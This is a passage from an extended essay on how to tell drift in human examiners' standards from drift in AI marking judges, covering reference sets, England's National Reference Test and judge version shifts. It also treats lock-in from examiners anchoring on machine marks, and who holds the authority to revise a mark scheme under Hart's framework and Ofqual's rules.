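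Appealing to what informed users would prefer works for flattery, but for medical advice it means giving up the view that preferences make a reply correct. Informed users would prefer a reply that correctly identifies their illness because it is correct. Their preference doesn't make it correct, just as Socrates thought the gods' love didn't make an action pious. With tone, however, a reply can be better because users like it.

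Comparisons also can't establish that a reply is helpful. An annotator who picks the better of two useless replies produces the same kind of data as one who picks the better of two excellent ones. Adding ten points to every score in the Bradley–Terry model leaves its predictions unchanged, so no score marks the threshold where replies start to be helpful. FrontierCode has such a threshold only because maintainers decided which faults would block a merge.

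Under Coyne's authority model, a group of annotators could settle what a chatbot should do without claiming to have found the correct answer. But they would have to be a random or representative sample of the public, and the developer would have to agree to be bound by their judgments. Annotators chosen because they agree with the developer can't have this authority, and users who happen to press a thumbs-up button aren't a representative sample either.

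Coyne recommends dividing annotation into dimensions and giving annotators the role that suits each dimension. For the tired user, doctors could judge whether a reply mentions the right causes, a representative group of users could say which tone they prefer, and employees could check the reply against company policy. Preferences would then set the standard for tone, but they would be at most evidence about whether the medical content is right.

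Developers still have to combine these judgments into a single reward, and none of the three groups has said how far a pleasant tone can make up for a missing warning. If developers try several weightings and keep whichever version users like best, user approval again determines how much the doctors' judgment counts.

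## How can drift in the standard be told apart from drift in the judge?

An AI judge that matched an exam board's examiners when the board first tested it may stop matching them a few years later. The examiners may have gradually changed how they mark, which is standard drift. The judge may have changed, perhaps after an update, which is judge drift. Or the essays may have changed, so that more of them are now the kind that the examiners and the judge never agreed on.

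### Where a gap of 0.8 comes from

To separate these changes, the board needs a reference set, a fixed collection of essays that people and the machine mark again at intervals. In a hypothetical example, a panel of examiners and the machine both gave the reference set an average of 12.0 marks out of 20 in 2024. In 2026, a new panel and the current version of the machine marked the same essays without seeing the earlier marks. They also marked a sample of the 2026 essays.

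| | Reference set, marked in 2024 | Reference set, marked in 2026 | New essays, marked in 2026 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Examiners | 12.0 | 11.4 | 11.9 |
| AI judge | 12.0 | 12.2 | 12.7 |

The essays in the reference set haven't changed, so any difference between the first two columns comes from the markers. The examiners' average has fallen by 0.6 and the machine's has risen by 0.2, which together make up the 0.8 gap. Both score the new essays 0.5 higher than the old ones, so the 2026 students seem to have written better essays.

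The examiners had become stricter and the essays had improved, and the two changes nearly cancelled out in the examiners' average. Without the middle column, the board would probably blame the machine for the gap between its marks and the examiners'. If the reference set is typical of the 2024 essays, the examiners' average would seem to have barely moved, from 12.0 to 11.9, while the machine's rose from 12.0 to 12.7. The board could learn even less from the 2026 marks alone, since stricter examiners, a more generous machine, or any mixture of the two could produce the same gap.

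The 0.6 could still be an accident of who was on the panel. Suppose some examiners are naturally stricter than others, and their average marks have a standard deviation of one mark. The difference between two panels of five then has a standard deviation of

$$\sqrt{\frac{1}{5}+\frac{1}{5}} \approx 0.63,$$

so a difference of 0.6 would be unremarkable even if the community hadn't changed at all. Giving each panel more essays wouldn't help, because the same ten people would be marking them. With 50 examiners on each panel, the standard deviation falls to 0.2, and chance becomes an unlikely explanation.

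### Marking old answers again

Testing organisations already check human markers this way. In *Using Ordinal Rescore Measures to Monitor Rater Drift*, Donoghue and Sgammato describe "trend scoring", in which the markers of a later exam rescore some answers from an earlier one.

How the organisation selects those answers matters. Donoghue, McClellan and Hess (2022) show in *Investigating Constructed-Response Scoring Over Time* that two common statistics, the rate of exact agreement and the t-statistic, can both mislead. Suppose a board picks equal numbers of answers at every mark, although high marks are rare. Some high-scoring answers got their high marks from a generous first marker, so new markers will tend to give them less even if nobody has drifted. Low-scoring answers will tend to gain, but the sample contains too many high-scoring ones for the two effects to cancel out. The board can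 correct the average by weighting each mark by how common it is among all the answers, but the usual significance tests may still be unreliable.

A change in procedure can also look like a change in the markers. In the American national writing assessment, agreement among markers differed significantly between 2002 and 2007. NCES, the government agency that publishes the results, attributes this mainly to new scoring policies. In 2002, markers often discussed difficult answers in pairs or groups, but by 2007 each marker worked alone.

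### England's National Reference Test

With a reference set of essays, different markers score the same answers. England's National Reference Test instead gives the same questions to different students. GCSE papers contain new questions every year, so when more students get high marks, the students may be better, the paper easier or the marking more generous. The test helps Ofqual tell these explanations apart.

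Ofqual's *Background report* describes a one-hour test in English or maths, taken each February and March by a representative sample of students who will soon take their GCSEs. Visiting administrators bring the booklets and take them away afterwards, which keeps the questions secret. Two people mark each of the longer English answers without seeing each other's marks. Statisticians then put the students from every year on a single scale and estimate how many reached the level that earned a particular GCSE grade in 2017.

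*National Reference Test results digest 2026* (Burge and Benson, 2026) reports that the share of students at or above the level of a 2017 grade 7 in maths (the top grade is 9) rose from 19.9% in 2017 to 23.9% in 2026. An easier paper couldn't explain the rise, but a change in the sample of schools or greater effort by students might, and Ofqual's *National Reference Test annual statement 2026* (2026) considers both. The 2026 students reported making less effort than those in 2017. Results also tend to dip when a new exam is introduced and then recover, and 2017 was the first year of the current GCSEs. Ofqual still concluded that there had been a "genuine improvement", as *The 2026 National Reference Test* (2026) calls it, and told exam boards to set the boundaries for the higher maths grades lower than they otherwise would have.

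In English, the share at or above grade 4 fell from 69.9% to 66.1%, but Ofqual made no adjustment because it saw no clear, sustained trend. The difference between the two decisions is partly a matter of judgment. The English figure has been below its 2017 level in every later year, while the maths figure reached 24.4% in 2020, dropped to 20.0% in 2023 and then recovered. But Ofqual had been cautious about maths too. It made no adjustment in 2019, 2024 or 2025, although the results were significantly higher than in 2017.

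The people running the test also have to guard against changes in its marking. Each year, statisticians look for questions that have become easier or harder relative to the rest, and experts then look for a reason. In 2026, they stopped using two English questions to link results across years. Markers had applied a different standard to one, and news events may have influenced students' answers to the other.

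This check compares each question with the others, so it can't reveal a change that affects them all. If every marker became slightly stricter about everything, students would seem to have got worse. The markers also receive hidden answers with agreed marks, but these would reveal the change only if those marks were agreed in an earlier year.

### When a new version marks differently

Re-marking a reference set is much easier for a machine than for a panel of examiners. In *LLM Judges as Raters*, Sunkavalli (2026) had twelve language models mark 977 practice essays for Brazil's national high school exam on a scale from 0 to 1,000. All five version changes in the study shifted the average mark. On average, Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave 133 points less than Sonnet 4.5, while Amazon's Nova 2 Lite gave 125 points more than Nova Lite. If a school had switched from Sonnet 4.5 to 4.6 between two equally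 good year groups, the second group would have seemed much worse.

Having both versions mark the same 20 essays was usually enough to detect four of the five shifts. The smallest shift, 19 points between two versions of Claude Opus, required about 100 essays. One model became unavailable partway through the study. A board may likewise be unable to run an old version again, so it should keep every mark a machine gives to its reference set.

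The average score can hide a more serious change. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (Zhang and Yang, 2026) tested three pairs of older and newer models on proposals for machine-learning research. The newer Qwen was more lenient overall. The newer Gemma was stricter on weak proposals but more lenient on strong ones, and the newer Mistral gave 93% of the proposals the same score.

In the exam example, the machine's average could have risen by 0.2 because every essay gained 0.2, or because half the essays gained 1.2 and the other half lost 0.8. Subtracting 0.2 from every mark would fix the first problem, but in the second case it would leave half the marks a full point too high and half a full point too low. Zhang and Yang therefore recommend recalibrating a new judge only if it still puts the cases in the same order. If the order has changed by more than the judge's ordinary randomness, users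 should score the cases again or keep the old version. They shouldn't use a judge that has stopped distinguishing between cases.

Companies that use an AI judge to monitor a chatbot face a similar problem, since a falling score could mean a worse chatbot or a stricter judge. Li (2026), in *Who Drifted*, has the judge repeatedly re-score 200 old items that people have rated. Changes to the chatbot can't affect these items, so if their scores move, the judge must have changed.

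A common way to watch for such a change is to run a statistical test after every new score. Li found that this raised a false alarm in 75% of runs in which nothing had changed, because each test is another chance to be unlucky. Li's alternative works like gambling with pretend money. The monitor starts with one unit and keeps betting that the judge has changed. If the judge hasn't changed, the bets are fair, and for any α between 0 and 1,

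$$P(\text{the money ever reaches } 1/\alpha) \leq \alpha.$$

A monitor that raises the alarm when its money has grown tenfold therefore has at most a 10% chance of giving a false alarm, however long it runs. Li uses a higher threshold because the monitor makes several bets at once. The method detected a switch from Gemini 3.1 Pro to Gemini 3.5 Flash in all 60 runs on one dataset and in 50 of 60 on another.

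Li's method compares the judge with people's original ratings, which is a weakness if the evaluators can change the standard. Suppose the machine in the exam example had stayed at 12.0 while the examiners moved to 11.4. The monitor would correctly show that the machine hadn't changed, but the machine would now be 0.6 marks more generous than the examiners. Li acknowledges that the ratings can go stale and suggests having people rate the items again from time to time. A board that does this should also keep the old ratings, because it can't measure drift in the standard without them.

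### People revise their criteria as they judge

A standard can change without anyone deciding to change it, partly because people work out what they want by looking at examples. Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues (2024) named this "criteria drift" in *Who Validates the Validators?* They watched nine practitioners use EvalGen, a tool for building automatic checks on a language model's output. The model's task was to pick out the people, companies and other entities mentioned in tweets. The participants chose their criteria and graded outputs as good or bad, and EvalGen searched for checks that matched their grades.

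Five of the nine participants wanted new criteria after seeing kinds of bad output they hadn't expected, and also reinterpreted criteria they already had. Two of them at first failed any output that included something other than a proper noun, but later decided it was enough for most of the entities to be proper nouns. One participant twice gave a bad grade just to be consistent with earlier grades, even though they didn't think the output was bad.

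Shankar and colleagues doubt that the participants' criteria would have settled with more time, because the criteria depended on which outputs the participants happened to see. The study was too small and its sessions too short to test this. But a panel's standard may shift even within a short session, which matters for a reference set. If the panel marks all the old essays before the new ones, the shift will look like a difference between the two groups of students. Mixing the essays in a random order avoids this problem.

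More recent work builds such changes into the method. In *Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons* (2025), the criteria for a model's replies grow during its training, as comparisons between replies expose new faults. One added criterion penalises replies that list too many things. *RubricCraft* (2026) also looks for criteria where solutions diverge. Revising criteria this way probably improves them, but scores from the start and end of a project aren't comparable unless someone rescores the early output.

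Changing the written criteria may not change what an AI judge does. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) reversed the meaning of criteria for judging health conversations, which should have reversed every verdict. The verdict changed in only 16.8% of the cases involving Gemma and 32.2% of those involving Llama. Mistral-7B, a small model, wrote the reversed criteria, so some may have been faulty. Still, a board that revises its mark scheme should have the machine mark the reference set again to check that the marks move in the intended direction.

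### Error or legitimate development?

In the exam example, the current examiners give the same essays 0.6 marks less on average than the 2024 examiners did. They may have become careless, picked up a prejudice, or noticed a weakness that the earlier panel overlooked, and the average doesn't show which. The board can't just check which marks are right, because that depends partly on which panel sets the standard.

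Carelessness is the easiest explanation to test. Guerdan and colleagues distinguish lapses of attention from real differences in how raters interpret a task. To check which is present, the board could ask the panel to mark some of the essays again. Lapses should mostly affect different essays the second time, while a new interpretation should lower the marks of the same ones, though that consistency wouldn't show that the interpretation is a good one.

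The board should therefore also ask the examiners for their reasons. Suppose they say that they now expect an essay to answer objections to its argument. If the half of the essays that do this have kept their marks, while the other half have lost 1.2 marks each, this fits their explanation, and the board can ask whether the mark scheme supports it. If the essays that lost marks mainly have untidy handwriting instead, the examiners may be wrong about their own reasons.

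It also matters whether anyone made the change openly. If senior examiners debated it, added it to the mark scheme and told schools, students had a chance to prepare, and it is easier to regard the change as legitimate. But an open decision can still be a bad one, and a standard can develop properly without any announcement, as when jurors apply a new idea of reasonable care.

Finally, the board can test whether the change survives discussion. It could show the panel the essays whose marks fell the most, with the best reasons for both the old and new marks, without saying which are older. If the examiners return to the old marks, they had probably overlooked something. If they keep the new ones and some of the 2024 examiners come to agree, that is good evidence of development, but not proof, because a shared prejudice could also survive discussion.

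The participants who relaxed their rule about proper nouns show why this evidence is necessary. They may have realised that the rule was too strict, or they may just have got used to the model's mistakes, and their grades would look the same either way.

### How reference sets stop working

Reference essays can become dated, for example if they discuss a recent election, and an examiner who marks one down for that isn't necessarily being stricter with current work. The board can replace dated essays if its examiners mark the old and new ones together for a while, so that it can compare them. The National Reference Test prepares replacements in a similar way, by giving about a fifth of its students a booklet of half existing and half new questions. But errors accumulate. If each replacement adds an independent error of about 0.1 marks, the total error after nine replacements will be about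 0.3 marks.

The reference set may also have been atypical from the start. In Zhang and Yang's study, the newer Gemma was 0.30 standard deviations stricter than the old one on a small set that included proposals chosen for being clearly sound or clearly flawed. On a larger, more ordinary set, the difference was 0.11 and could have been due to chance.

A model's developer may also have trained it on the reference set. If the training data included the essays and their marks, the model could keep giving those essays the old marks while its marks for everything else drifted. Zhang and Yang found that the newer Qwen could correctly identify 29% of the proposals, compared with 12% for the older one, but they note that recognising a proposal doesn't prove that the model trained on it. Sunkavalli tested for memorisation by giving models the first 150 words of an essay and comparing their continuations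 with the original, and found no sign of it. That test could miss a model that remembered an essay's mark but not its wording. The board can keep the essays secret as a precaution, but it has to send them to the model for marking, so it also needs the provider's agreement not to train on them.

The panel may be the hardest part to keep independent. By 2026, many examiners may have spent two years checking the machine's marks, and anchoring may have shifted their own sense of what an essay deserves. Hiding the machine's marks during the re-marking wouldn't undo any such shift. If the panel and the machine both gave the reference set 12.2, the board could tell from the old marks that both had moved by 0.2, but not whether the examiners had moved because of the machine.

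To find out, the board could randomly assign some examiners to work without ever seeing AI marks. If they still averaged 12.0 while their colleagues averaged 12.2, exposure to AI marks would be the likely cause of the difference. The board would have to set up this group before AI marking became routine, because afterwards it might struggle to find examiners whose standards AI marks had not already influenced.

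## Can automation lock a standard in?

Suppose an exam board trains a marking machine on its examiners' past marks. The examiners see the machine's mark before they give their own and move towards it, as the Greek teachers seem to have done with a suggested mark. Their marks become official, and the board trains the next version on them, so each version learns partly from the one before it. If the examiners come to think the old standard was wrong, their marks may hardly show it, and the next version will have little evidence of their changed view to learn from. This could lead to lock-in, where a standard persists because the process applying it suppresses the judgments that would have changed it.

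There is good experimental evidence that people move towards a machine's suggestions. Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025), in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, had crowdworkers label quotes from conversations in New York about Covid and vaccines. Five people read each quote and chose from 20 labels, such as "mistrust or skepticism". When they worked unaided, a majority of the five chose only 40% of the labels GPT-4 had suggested for the same quotes. When other crowdworkers saw the suggestions, majorities chose 81% to 87% of them, depending on how the screen displayed them. GPT-4 scored 0.47 out of 1 against the unaided labels and 0.79 against the assisted ones.

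Some of this movement may have been an improvement, if the suggestions helped people notice labels they had missed. But crowdworkers who saw suggestions from another model, Llama, also raised Llama's score to 0.79, although the two models' labels matched each other less closely (0.62). So people were probably following whichever model they saw. Trained examiners might resist the suggestions more than crowdworkers doing a deliberately ambiguous task. The task also took only about half an hour, so the experiment doesn't show whether people kept judging differently.

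### A small model of the loop

The numbers here are invented, to illustrate how the loop works. Let 0 stand for an old standard, on which essays lose marks for stating their conclusion first, and 1 for a new one, on which they don't. All the examiners change their unaided view from 0 to 1 at the same time. But their verdicts give a weight of a to the machine's mark and only 1 − a to their own view. After each exam session, the board retrains the machine on that session's verdicts. If vₙ is the verdict in session n, then

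$$v_n = a\,v_{n-1} + (1-a)\cdot 1, \qquad v_0 = 0, \qquad \text{so} \qquad 1 - v_n = a^n.$$

The table shows how far the verdicts still are from the examiners' own view.

| Sessions since the examiners changed their view | Retrained, a = 0.5 | Retrained, a = 0.9 | Never retrained, a = 0.9 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| 5 | 0.03 | 0.59 | 0.90 |
| 10 | 0.00 | 0.35 | 0.90 |
| 22 | 0.00 | 0.10 | 0.90 |

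If the board never retrains the machine, the verdicts rise to 0.1 and stay there. With retraining, they eventually reach the new standard, so automation delays the change rather than locking in the old standard. But for an annual exam, 22 sessions means 22 years, and the examiners may have changed their minds again by then. If their view moves by a steady amount every year, the verdicts end up trailing it by a/(1 − a) years' worth of change, or nine years' worth when a is 0.9.

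The board wouldn't detect the problem by checking how well the machine agrees with the examiners. In the first session after the change, when the machine is most out of date, the examiners' own view differs from the machine's mark by one point, but their verdicts differ from it by only 0.1.

So far the examiners have kept their own view even after giving many verdicts that went against it, but in practice people may get used to the marks they give. If the examiners' unaided view moves 10% of the way towards the verdicts after each session, the two eventually meet at about 0.53, and nearly half of the change never happens, even though the board retrained the machine every time. This is true lock-in, and by the end no examiner notices any conflict between her own view and the marks she awards.

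Collecting fresh marks from unassisted examiners wouldn't undo this, because by then their own view would be 0.53. *The social consequences of AI delegation* (Ferraz de Arruda and Moreno, 2026) likewise argues that developers can filter machine-written text out of training data, but that this doesn't restore the independence of people whom machines have already influenced.

Retraining can also restore the average of people's preferences without restoring the differences between them. *Linguistic Monoculture in LLM-Assisted Language Use* (Thejaswi, Kulshreshta and Oettershagen, 2026) analyses a similar loop in which people write with the help of a shared language model. Each writer has a preferred style that never changes, and gives some weight to the model's. If the model stays fixed, writers end up partway between their own style and the model's. If developers keep retraining the model on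 what the writers produce, and all the writers give it the same weight, its style settles at the average of their preferred styles. But the differences between writers shrink by the same amount in both cases.

Suppose two examiners would give an essay 12 and 16 on their own, and both give the machine a weight of 0.9. By the same mathematics, the machine settles at 14, the average of their own marks, but the examiners now award 13.8 and 14.2. If the examiner who prefers 16 gives the machine a weight of only 0.5, it settles at about 15.3, because the examiners who follow the machine least have the most influence on it.

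### The lock-in hypothesis

The models so far don't include confidence, which matters because a confident person is harder to move. Qiu, He and colleagues (2025), in *The Lock-in Hypothesis*, build a model in which people and an AI system can make each other too confident. One AI system and N − 1 people try to estimate an unknown number, μ. Each person keeps taking noisy measurements of it. In every round the AI system pools the people's estimates and announces the result, which each person then combines with their own measurements. The people don't talk to each other. A trust matrix records how much weight each participant gives to each of the others. With three people, and the AI system in the first row and column, it is

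$$W = \begin{bmatrix} 0 & \lambda_1 & \lambda_1 & \lambda_1 \\ \lambda_2 & 0 & 0 & 0 \\ \lambda_2 & 0 & 0 & 0 \\ \lambda_2 & 0 & 0 & 0 \end{bmatrix}.$$

Here λ₁ is the AI system's trust in each person and λ₂ is each person's trust in the AI system. A value of 1 means taking the other's stated confidence at face value, and 0.1 means discounting it tenfold.

Each person treats the AI system's estimate as independent evidence, although it already contains that person's own earlier estimate. Confidence can therefore travel in a circle. If the AI system becomes one unit more confident, each person's confidence rises by λ₂. The AI system then hears from N − 1 more confident people and gives each of them a weight of λ₁, so its own confidence rises by a further

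$$(N-1)\lambda_1\lambda_2.$$

If this is greater than 1, each trip round the circle adds more confidence than the last, so confidence grows exponentially while evidence from new measurements accumulates at a steady rate. The group's early estimate, which is partly a matter of luck, soon outweighs anything people measure later. Qiu and colleagues prove that the group is certain to converge on μ at or below this threshold and has no chance of doing so above it. With 100 people and one AI system, λ₁ and λ₂ need to be only slightly above 0.1 to cross the threshold.

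Whether that is as easy to exceed as it looks depends on how trust changes with the size of the group. Qiu and colleagues note that people tend to trust each member of a large group less. If the AI system's trust in each person falls to 1/(N − 1), the expression above reduces to λ₂. Lock-in then requires people to treat the AI system's estimate as *more* certain than reported. People who knew that the system had learned from them could also discount its output, and Qiu and colleagues add that fact-checking may work against lock-in.

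Qiu and colleagues also simulated the loop with opinions in place of numbers. A small language model, GPT-4.1 Nano, played 100 people with views on four topics taken from a Reddit debating forum, such as whether population decline will be good for future generations. The same model played an authority, which read everyone's views and announced a combined one. The simulated people then revised their own views. On all four topics, their views bunched together near one end of the scale. On whether Ruth Bader Ginsburg failed her own ideals by not retiring from the Supreme Court earlier, views that had averaged about 0.5 ended up around 0.9.

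Simple averaging would have left the views near the middle, so something else in the loop was pushing them outwards. But people might behave quite differently from the language model that revised the views, which was instructed to consult an authority and received no new evidence about the topics.

For evidence about people, the researchers used WildChat, a dataset of 837,989 conversations that 167,062 users had with OpenAI's models over about a year, through a website not run by OpenAI. They measured the variety of ideas in the users' own messages, mainly about morality, politics and religion. If users and models were reinforcing each other's ideas, variety should have fallen over time, and fallen faster after the website switched to a model version trained on newer human data.

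The results were mixed. The variety of moral, political and religious ideas fell in conversations with GPT-4 but rose in conversations with GPT-3.5 Turbo. The variety of ideas of every kind fell with both models, but with GPT-3.5 Turbo it rose when the researchers removed messages that looked automated. The evidence about new versions is more consistent. On the main measure, the trend turned downwards at all three switches the researchers could study. Among the most active 1% of users, the estimated effect of a switch was negative on all six measures of variety, although only two were statistically significant.

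A fall in variety also doesn't necessarily mean lock-in. People who settle into a few routine uses of a chatbot will mention fewer ideas, whatever they believe, and a new version might suit some of those uses better than others. Qiu and colleagues similarly suggest that variety rose in some cases because people were learning to use the models for more things. They call their evidence early-stage and say they aren't certain why the drops occurred. No independent replication seems to have appeared. A year later, Ferraz de Arruda and Moreno wrote that the full loop, in which people's increasingly similar output trains the next model, was still unstudied.

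### Lock-in without a true answer

The theorem assumes that a true value exists, since it concerns a group that converges on a false one. *A Dynamic Model of Performative Human-ML Collaboration* (Sühr, Samadi and Farronato, 2024) makes the same assumption. In its model, people revise a machine's suggestions, and their revised answers train the next machine. Each machine is better than the last if people improve the suggestions, and worse if they degrade them. Quality can settle at several levels, some of them poor.

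Sühr and colleagues gave 1,408 people puzzles in which they had to choose the most valuable set of items within a weight limit, with suggestions of varying quality. People often improved on the suggestions, though they sometimes submitted something worse, and paying them for good answers made no difference. From these results, the researchers estimated that the loop would settle at about 92% of the best possible value, which they could calculate because each puzzle has a best answer. They warn that a company that can compare its machine only with people's decisions can't tell whether the loop is making results better or steadily worse.

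When evaluators themselves make an answer correct, there may be no independent answer to compare theirs with. Examiners deciding how many marks an essay should lose for stating its conclusion first aren't estimating a number that exists independently of them, so they can't converge on a false value. Qiu and colleagues say that where there is no objective truth, a population may lock in harmful beliefs instead of false ones, but that leaves open whose standard of harm to use.

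Lock-in can still mean that verdicts have stopped responding to the evaluators' own reasons and experience. In this sense, a standard is locked in if what examiners have read and heard gave them reason to change it, and they would have changed it without the machine's influence. A standard can stay the same for twenty years without being locked in, provided the examiners keep reading new kinds of essay, hear objections to the standard, and still think it is right. If only examiners who have never seen AI marks have changed their standard, and they can give good reasons for the change, the machine is probably keeping the others from changing theirs.

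Whether lock-in makes any marks wrong depends on the account of correctness. On the actual-verdict account it can't, because whatever the examiners award is correct. On the community account, the marks are wrong as long as the examiners' unaided view differs from their verdicts. Once both are 0.53, the marks are correct by the current community's standard, although the examiners would have objected before the machine influenced them. On the other two accounts, the marks could still be wrong, because examiners might return to 1 if they discussed the question for long enough, and the practice's reasons may support 1 whether or not they ever do.

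The double counting in Qiu and colleagues' model can also occur when there is no true answer. An examiner who sees that the machine's judgment matches hers may feel that a second marker has confirmed her view, although the machine learned that view from her and her colleagues. She then becomes more confident, and probably less open to objections, without having heard a new reason.

### Fewer dissents and fewer judges

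A minority view can change a standard only if someone expresses it. Suppose 15% of examiners would give credit for an unusual use of a historical source. If 20 examiners mark such essays unaided, the chance that none of them gives the credit is about 4%. If seeing the machine's marks reduces the 15% to 2%, that chance rises to about 67%, and the board may never learn that some examiners would have given the credit unaided.

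In Schroeder and colleagues' experiment, the five annotators unanimously chose 8% of GPT-4's suggested labels when they worked unaided, and 38% when the screen highlighted the suggestions in advance. Researchers usually treat such agreement as a sign of reliability, but here it came partly from showing everyone the same suggestions. Some of the lost disagreement was probably noise, but a board can't tell in advance which disagreements are careless and which could lead to a better standard.

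Examiners could ask a language model for objections to their standard, but they might get only familiar ones. *Argument Collapse* (2026) compared people's contributions to New York Times debates with arguments that language models wrote. Within a debate, 65.3% of people's main arguments were unique, compared with 3.4% of the models'. Prompting the models for variety helped, but a typical model still produced only about half of the distinct arguments people had made, and often missed the narrower ones. Asking a second company's model may not add much, given how uniformly models answered the question about a landlord's notice.

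Individuals also have too little incentive to dissent. In part of Thejaswi and colleagues' analysis, writers who conform gain clarity and fluency but ignore the value their distinctive style has for everyone else, so they may conform more than is good for the group. Similarly, an examiner who departs from the machine's mark may have to justify herself, while the whole profession benefits from the disagreement. Crootof (2019), in *"Cyborg Justice" and the Risk of Technological-Legal Lock-In*, expects that judges will tend to follow an algorithm's recommendation if they face more criticism for deciding against it than for following it.

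A standard can also stop developing because too few people apply it. English exam boards employ many practising teachers as seasonal examiners, who take what they learn back to their classrooms. Williamson warns that replacing them with machines could reduce the expertise available to schools and exam boards, and leave the boards vulnerable if a machine failed. Teachers could practise marking as professional development instead, but schools might give that a lower priority or stop paying for it once the initial enthusiasm faded.

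The evidence for this risk comes mostly from other occupations. Crootof cites airline pilots, who became worse at interpreting unusual data and keeping track of their position after autopilots were introduced. Examiners might lose their skill more slowly, or recover it with a few days' training.

Losing the experience of marking could matter more than losing the skill. EvalGen's users revised their criteria because they saw outputs they hadn't expected. Examiners who no longer read essays won't come across the ones that would have changed their minds. In the small model, their unaided view would never move from 0 to 1, so the board would have no gap to detect, and retraining the machine more often wouldn't help.

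### Precedent, stability and retraining

People already tie themselves to past judgments without machines. Courts follow precedent, and exam boards train new examiners on scripts that senior examiners have already marked. If these practices don't lock a standard in, it isn't clear why training a machine on old marks would.

Crootof answers that the common law, which judges develop case by case, has ways of changing as well as of staying the same. Judges learn from new experiences and eventually retire, and a series of small reinterpretations can add up to a large change. Software doesn't change in this way by itself, and its influence is harder to see. A lawyer can read a precedent and argue that it doesn't fit the present case, but an examiner may not realise that the machine's mark has anchored her own. The comparison with precedent therefore works only when evaluators can see which earlier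 judgments are guiding them and can depart from those judgments by giving a reason.

Letting people override the machine in exceptional cases isn't enough to make up for this. Crootof points out that when social attitudes change, the decisions that come to seem unfair are common ones, so they don't look like exceptions. For example, if the machine takes a mark off every essay that states its conclusion first, no single essay stands out as needing an override.

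People may also want stability, because it helps them plan and helps ensure that like cases are treated alike. Crootof compares choosing to lock in a rule to Odysseus having himself tied to the mast, and to countries adopting constitutions they know will be hard to amend. This defence succeeds when the people with authority over a standard deliberately chose to fix it and can later undo that choice. It is much weaker when a standard stays the same only because nobody paid for retraining. Even a deliberate choice favours the people in charge at the time over those who come later.

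Retraining is the most promising reply, because a company can retrain a machine much faster than a profession can retrain its members. But the training data matters more than the speed of retraining. Crootof mentions a proposal by the legal scholar Eugene Volokh to replace AI judges every three years to keep up with changing values. If each replacement were trained on verdicts that its predecessor had influenced, and a were 0.9, 59% of the original gap would remain after five replacements, or 15 years.

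If the board instead trained the next machine on marks from examiners who had worked unaided, and whose own view was still 1, the machine would give 1 at once. The other examiners' verdicts would reach 1 in the next session, however heavily they relied on the machine. Their reliance, which had slowed the change before, would now spread it through the profession in a single year, whether the change was good or bad.

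## Who keeps the authority to apply and revise the standard?

If retraining a machine can spread a new standard through a profession in a year, it matters who decides what the machine learns. The authority to revise a standard is separate from the authority to apply it. For example, an exam board could have a machine mark every essay and still let only its senior examiners change the mark scheme.

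### Giving verdicts and changing the standard

Hart's *The Concept of Law* distinguishes the power to apply rules from the power to revise them. Primary rules impose duties, such as keeping to a speed limit. Secondary rules are about the primary rules. A rule of recognition identifies which rules count as law in a society, such as those its parliament has enacted. Rules of change give certain people the power to make, amend or repeal rules, and rules of adjudication give certain people the power to make official decisions about whether someone has broken one.

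Similarly, examiners at an exam board recognise the final version of the mark scheme as the one to apply, senior examiners can change it, and ordinary examiners award marks under it. Different people can hold these powers. The scorer in Hart's cricket match gives final rulings but can't amend the rules, and a board could likewise let a machine award final marks without letting it change the mark scheme.

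Hart also saw why the powers are hard to separate. If a court has authority to decide whether someone has broken a rule, people will treat its decisions as authoritative about what the rule is. Similarly, teachers look at marked scripts to learn what examiners mean by "well-supported", and teach accordingly.

Suppose 2,000 examiners mark 300 essays each. If one of them thinks a "well-supported argument" needs at least two quotations, she affects 300 students out of 600,000, and teachers probably won't notice. If a machine marks all the essays and reads the phrase the same way, every student needs two quotations, and teachers will soon start telling them so. This changes the standard without changing the mark scheme, which only the senior examiners have the authority to amend. An update to the machine could remove the requirement or add another, even though nobody gave the company that supplies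 it any power over the exam.

A board could guard against this by treating a new version of the machine like an amendment to the mark scheme. The senior examiners would review how it marks a set of disputed essays and would have to approve it before it marked any real ones.

### Why Ofqual requires a person

Ofqual doesn't yet let exam boards leave even the verdicts to AI alone. As Gateway Qualifications' *AI not permitted as the sole marker of learners' work* (2023) explains, Ofqual defines an assessor as "a person who undertakes marking or the review of ...". An AI system therefore can't be the only marker or, by the same wording, the only reviewer of a mark. In Wales, Qualifications Wales' *Our updated position statement on artificial intelligence* lists using AI as an assessor among the uses likely to break its conditions.

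In 2024, Ofqual gave two reasons for its position. Its regulations require human judgment in marking decisions, and AI marking could be unfair because of bias, inaccuracy and a lack of transparency. Better AI could resolve the second objection, but even a machine that gave every essay the right mark wouldn't meet the requirement for human judgment.

That requirement needs its own justification. Ofqual's *Using AI in marking* (2026) describes high-stakes qualifications as a "social contract". Students put in years of work expecting trained people to mark it, so a board that used only a machine would break that contract even if the marks were the same. But this argument depends on what students "currently" expect, so if they came to trust machines more than examiners, it would support letting machines mark.

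The rule also allows some automatic marking. Ofqual doesn't count a system as AI if human experts have fixed which answers earn which marks and the system can't go beyond their decisions, so a computer can give a mark for "oxygen" if they listed it as a correct answer. A mark scheme for essays doesn't fix the marks in this way, even as part of a very detailed prompt, because the model still has to judge whether an argument is well supported.

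It is less clear how much the person has to do. Under Ofqual's definition, marking also involves using criteria to make judgements, so an examiner who approves a machine's mark after a glance arguably hasn't marked the essay. But the record wouldn't show whether she had glanced at the essay or read it carefully.

### A mark that no expert formed

Ofqual doesn't regulate university degrees, but universities in England and Wales have another reason to keep human markers. Students who have completed their university's complaints procedure can usually take a complaint to the Office of the Independent Adjudicator (OIA). But section 12 of the Higher Education Act 2004 excludes a complaint "to the extent that it relates to matters of academic judgment", so a student can't ask the OIA to decide that an essay given 58 deserved 65.

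According to the OIA's *Complaints we can and cannot review (Rule 4 and Rule 5)*, a decision by an academic counts as academic judgment only when it concerns a matter on which an academic expert's opinion is essential. Marks and degree classifications normally meet this test. The OIA can still examine the facts of a case, the fairness of the procedure and any evidence of bias.

In Wonkhe's *AI marking could cost universities their get out of jail free card* (2026), Jim Dickinson argues that universities could lose this protection by using AI to mark. In his view, the protection depends on an expert having looked at the work and formed a view. The OIA can investigate whether one did, because who or what decided a mark is a question of fact. An academic who signs off a machine's mark without assessing the work herself hasn't formed her own view, and if she does assess it, the university saves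 little or nothing.

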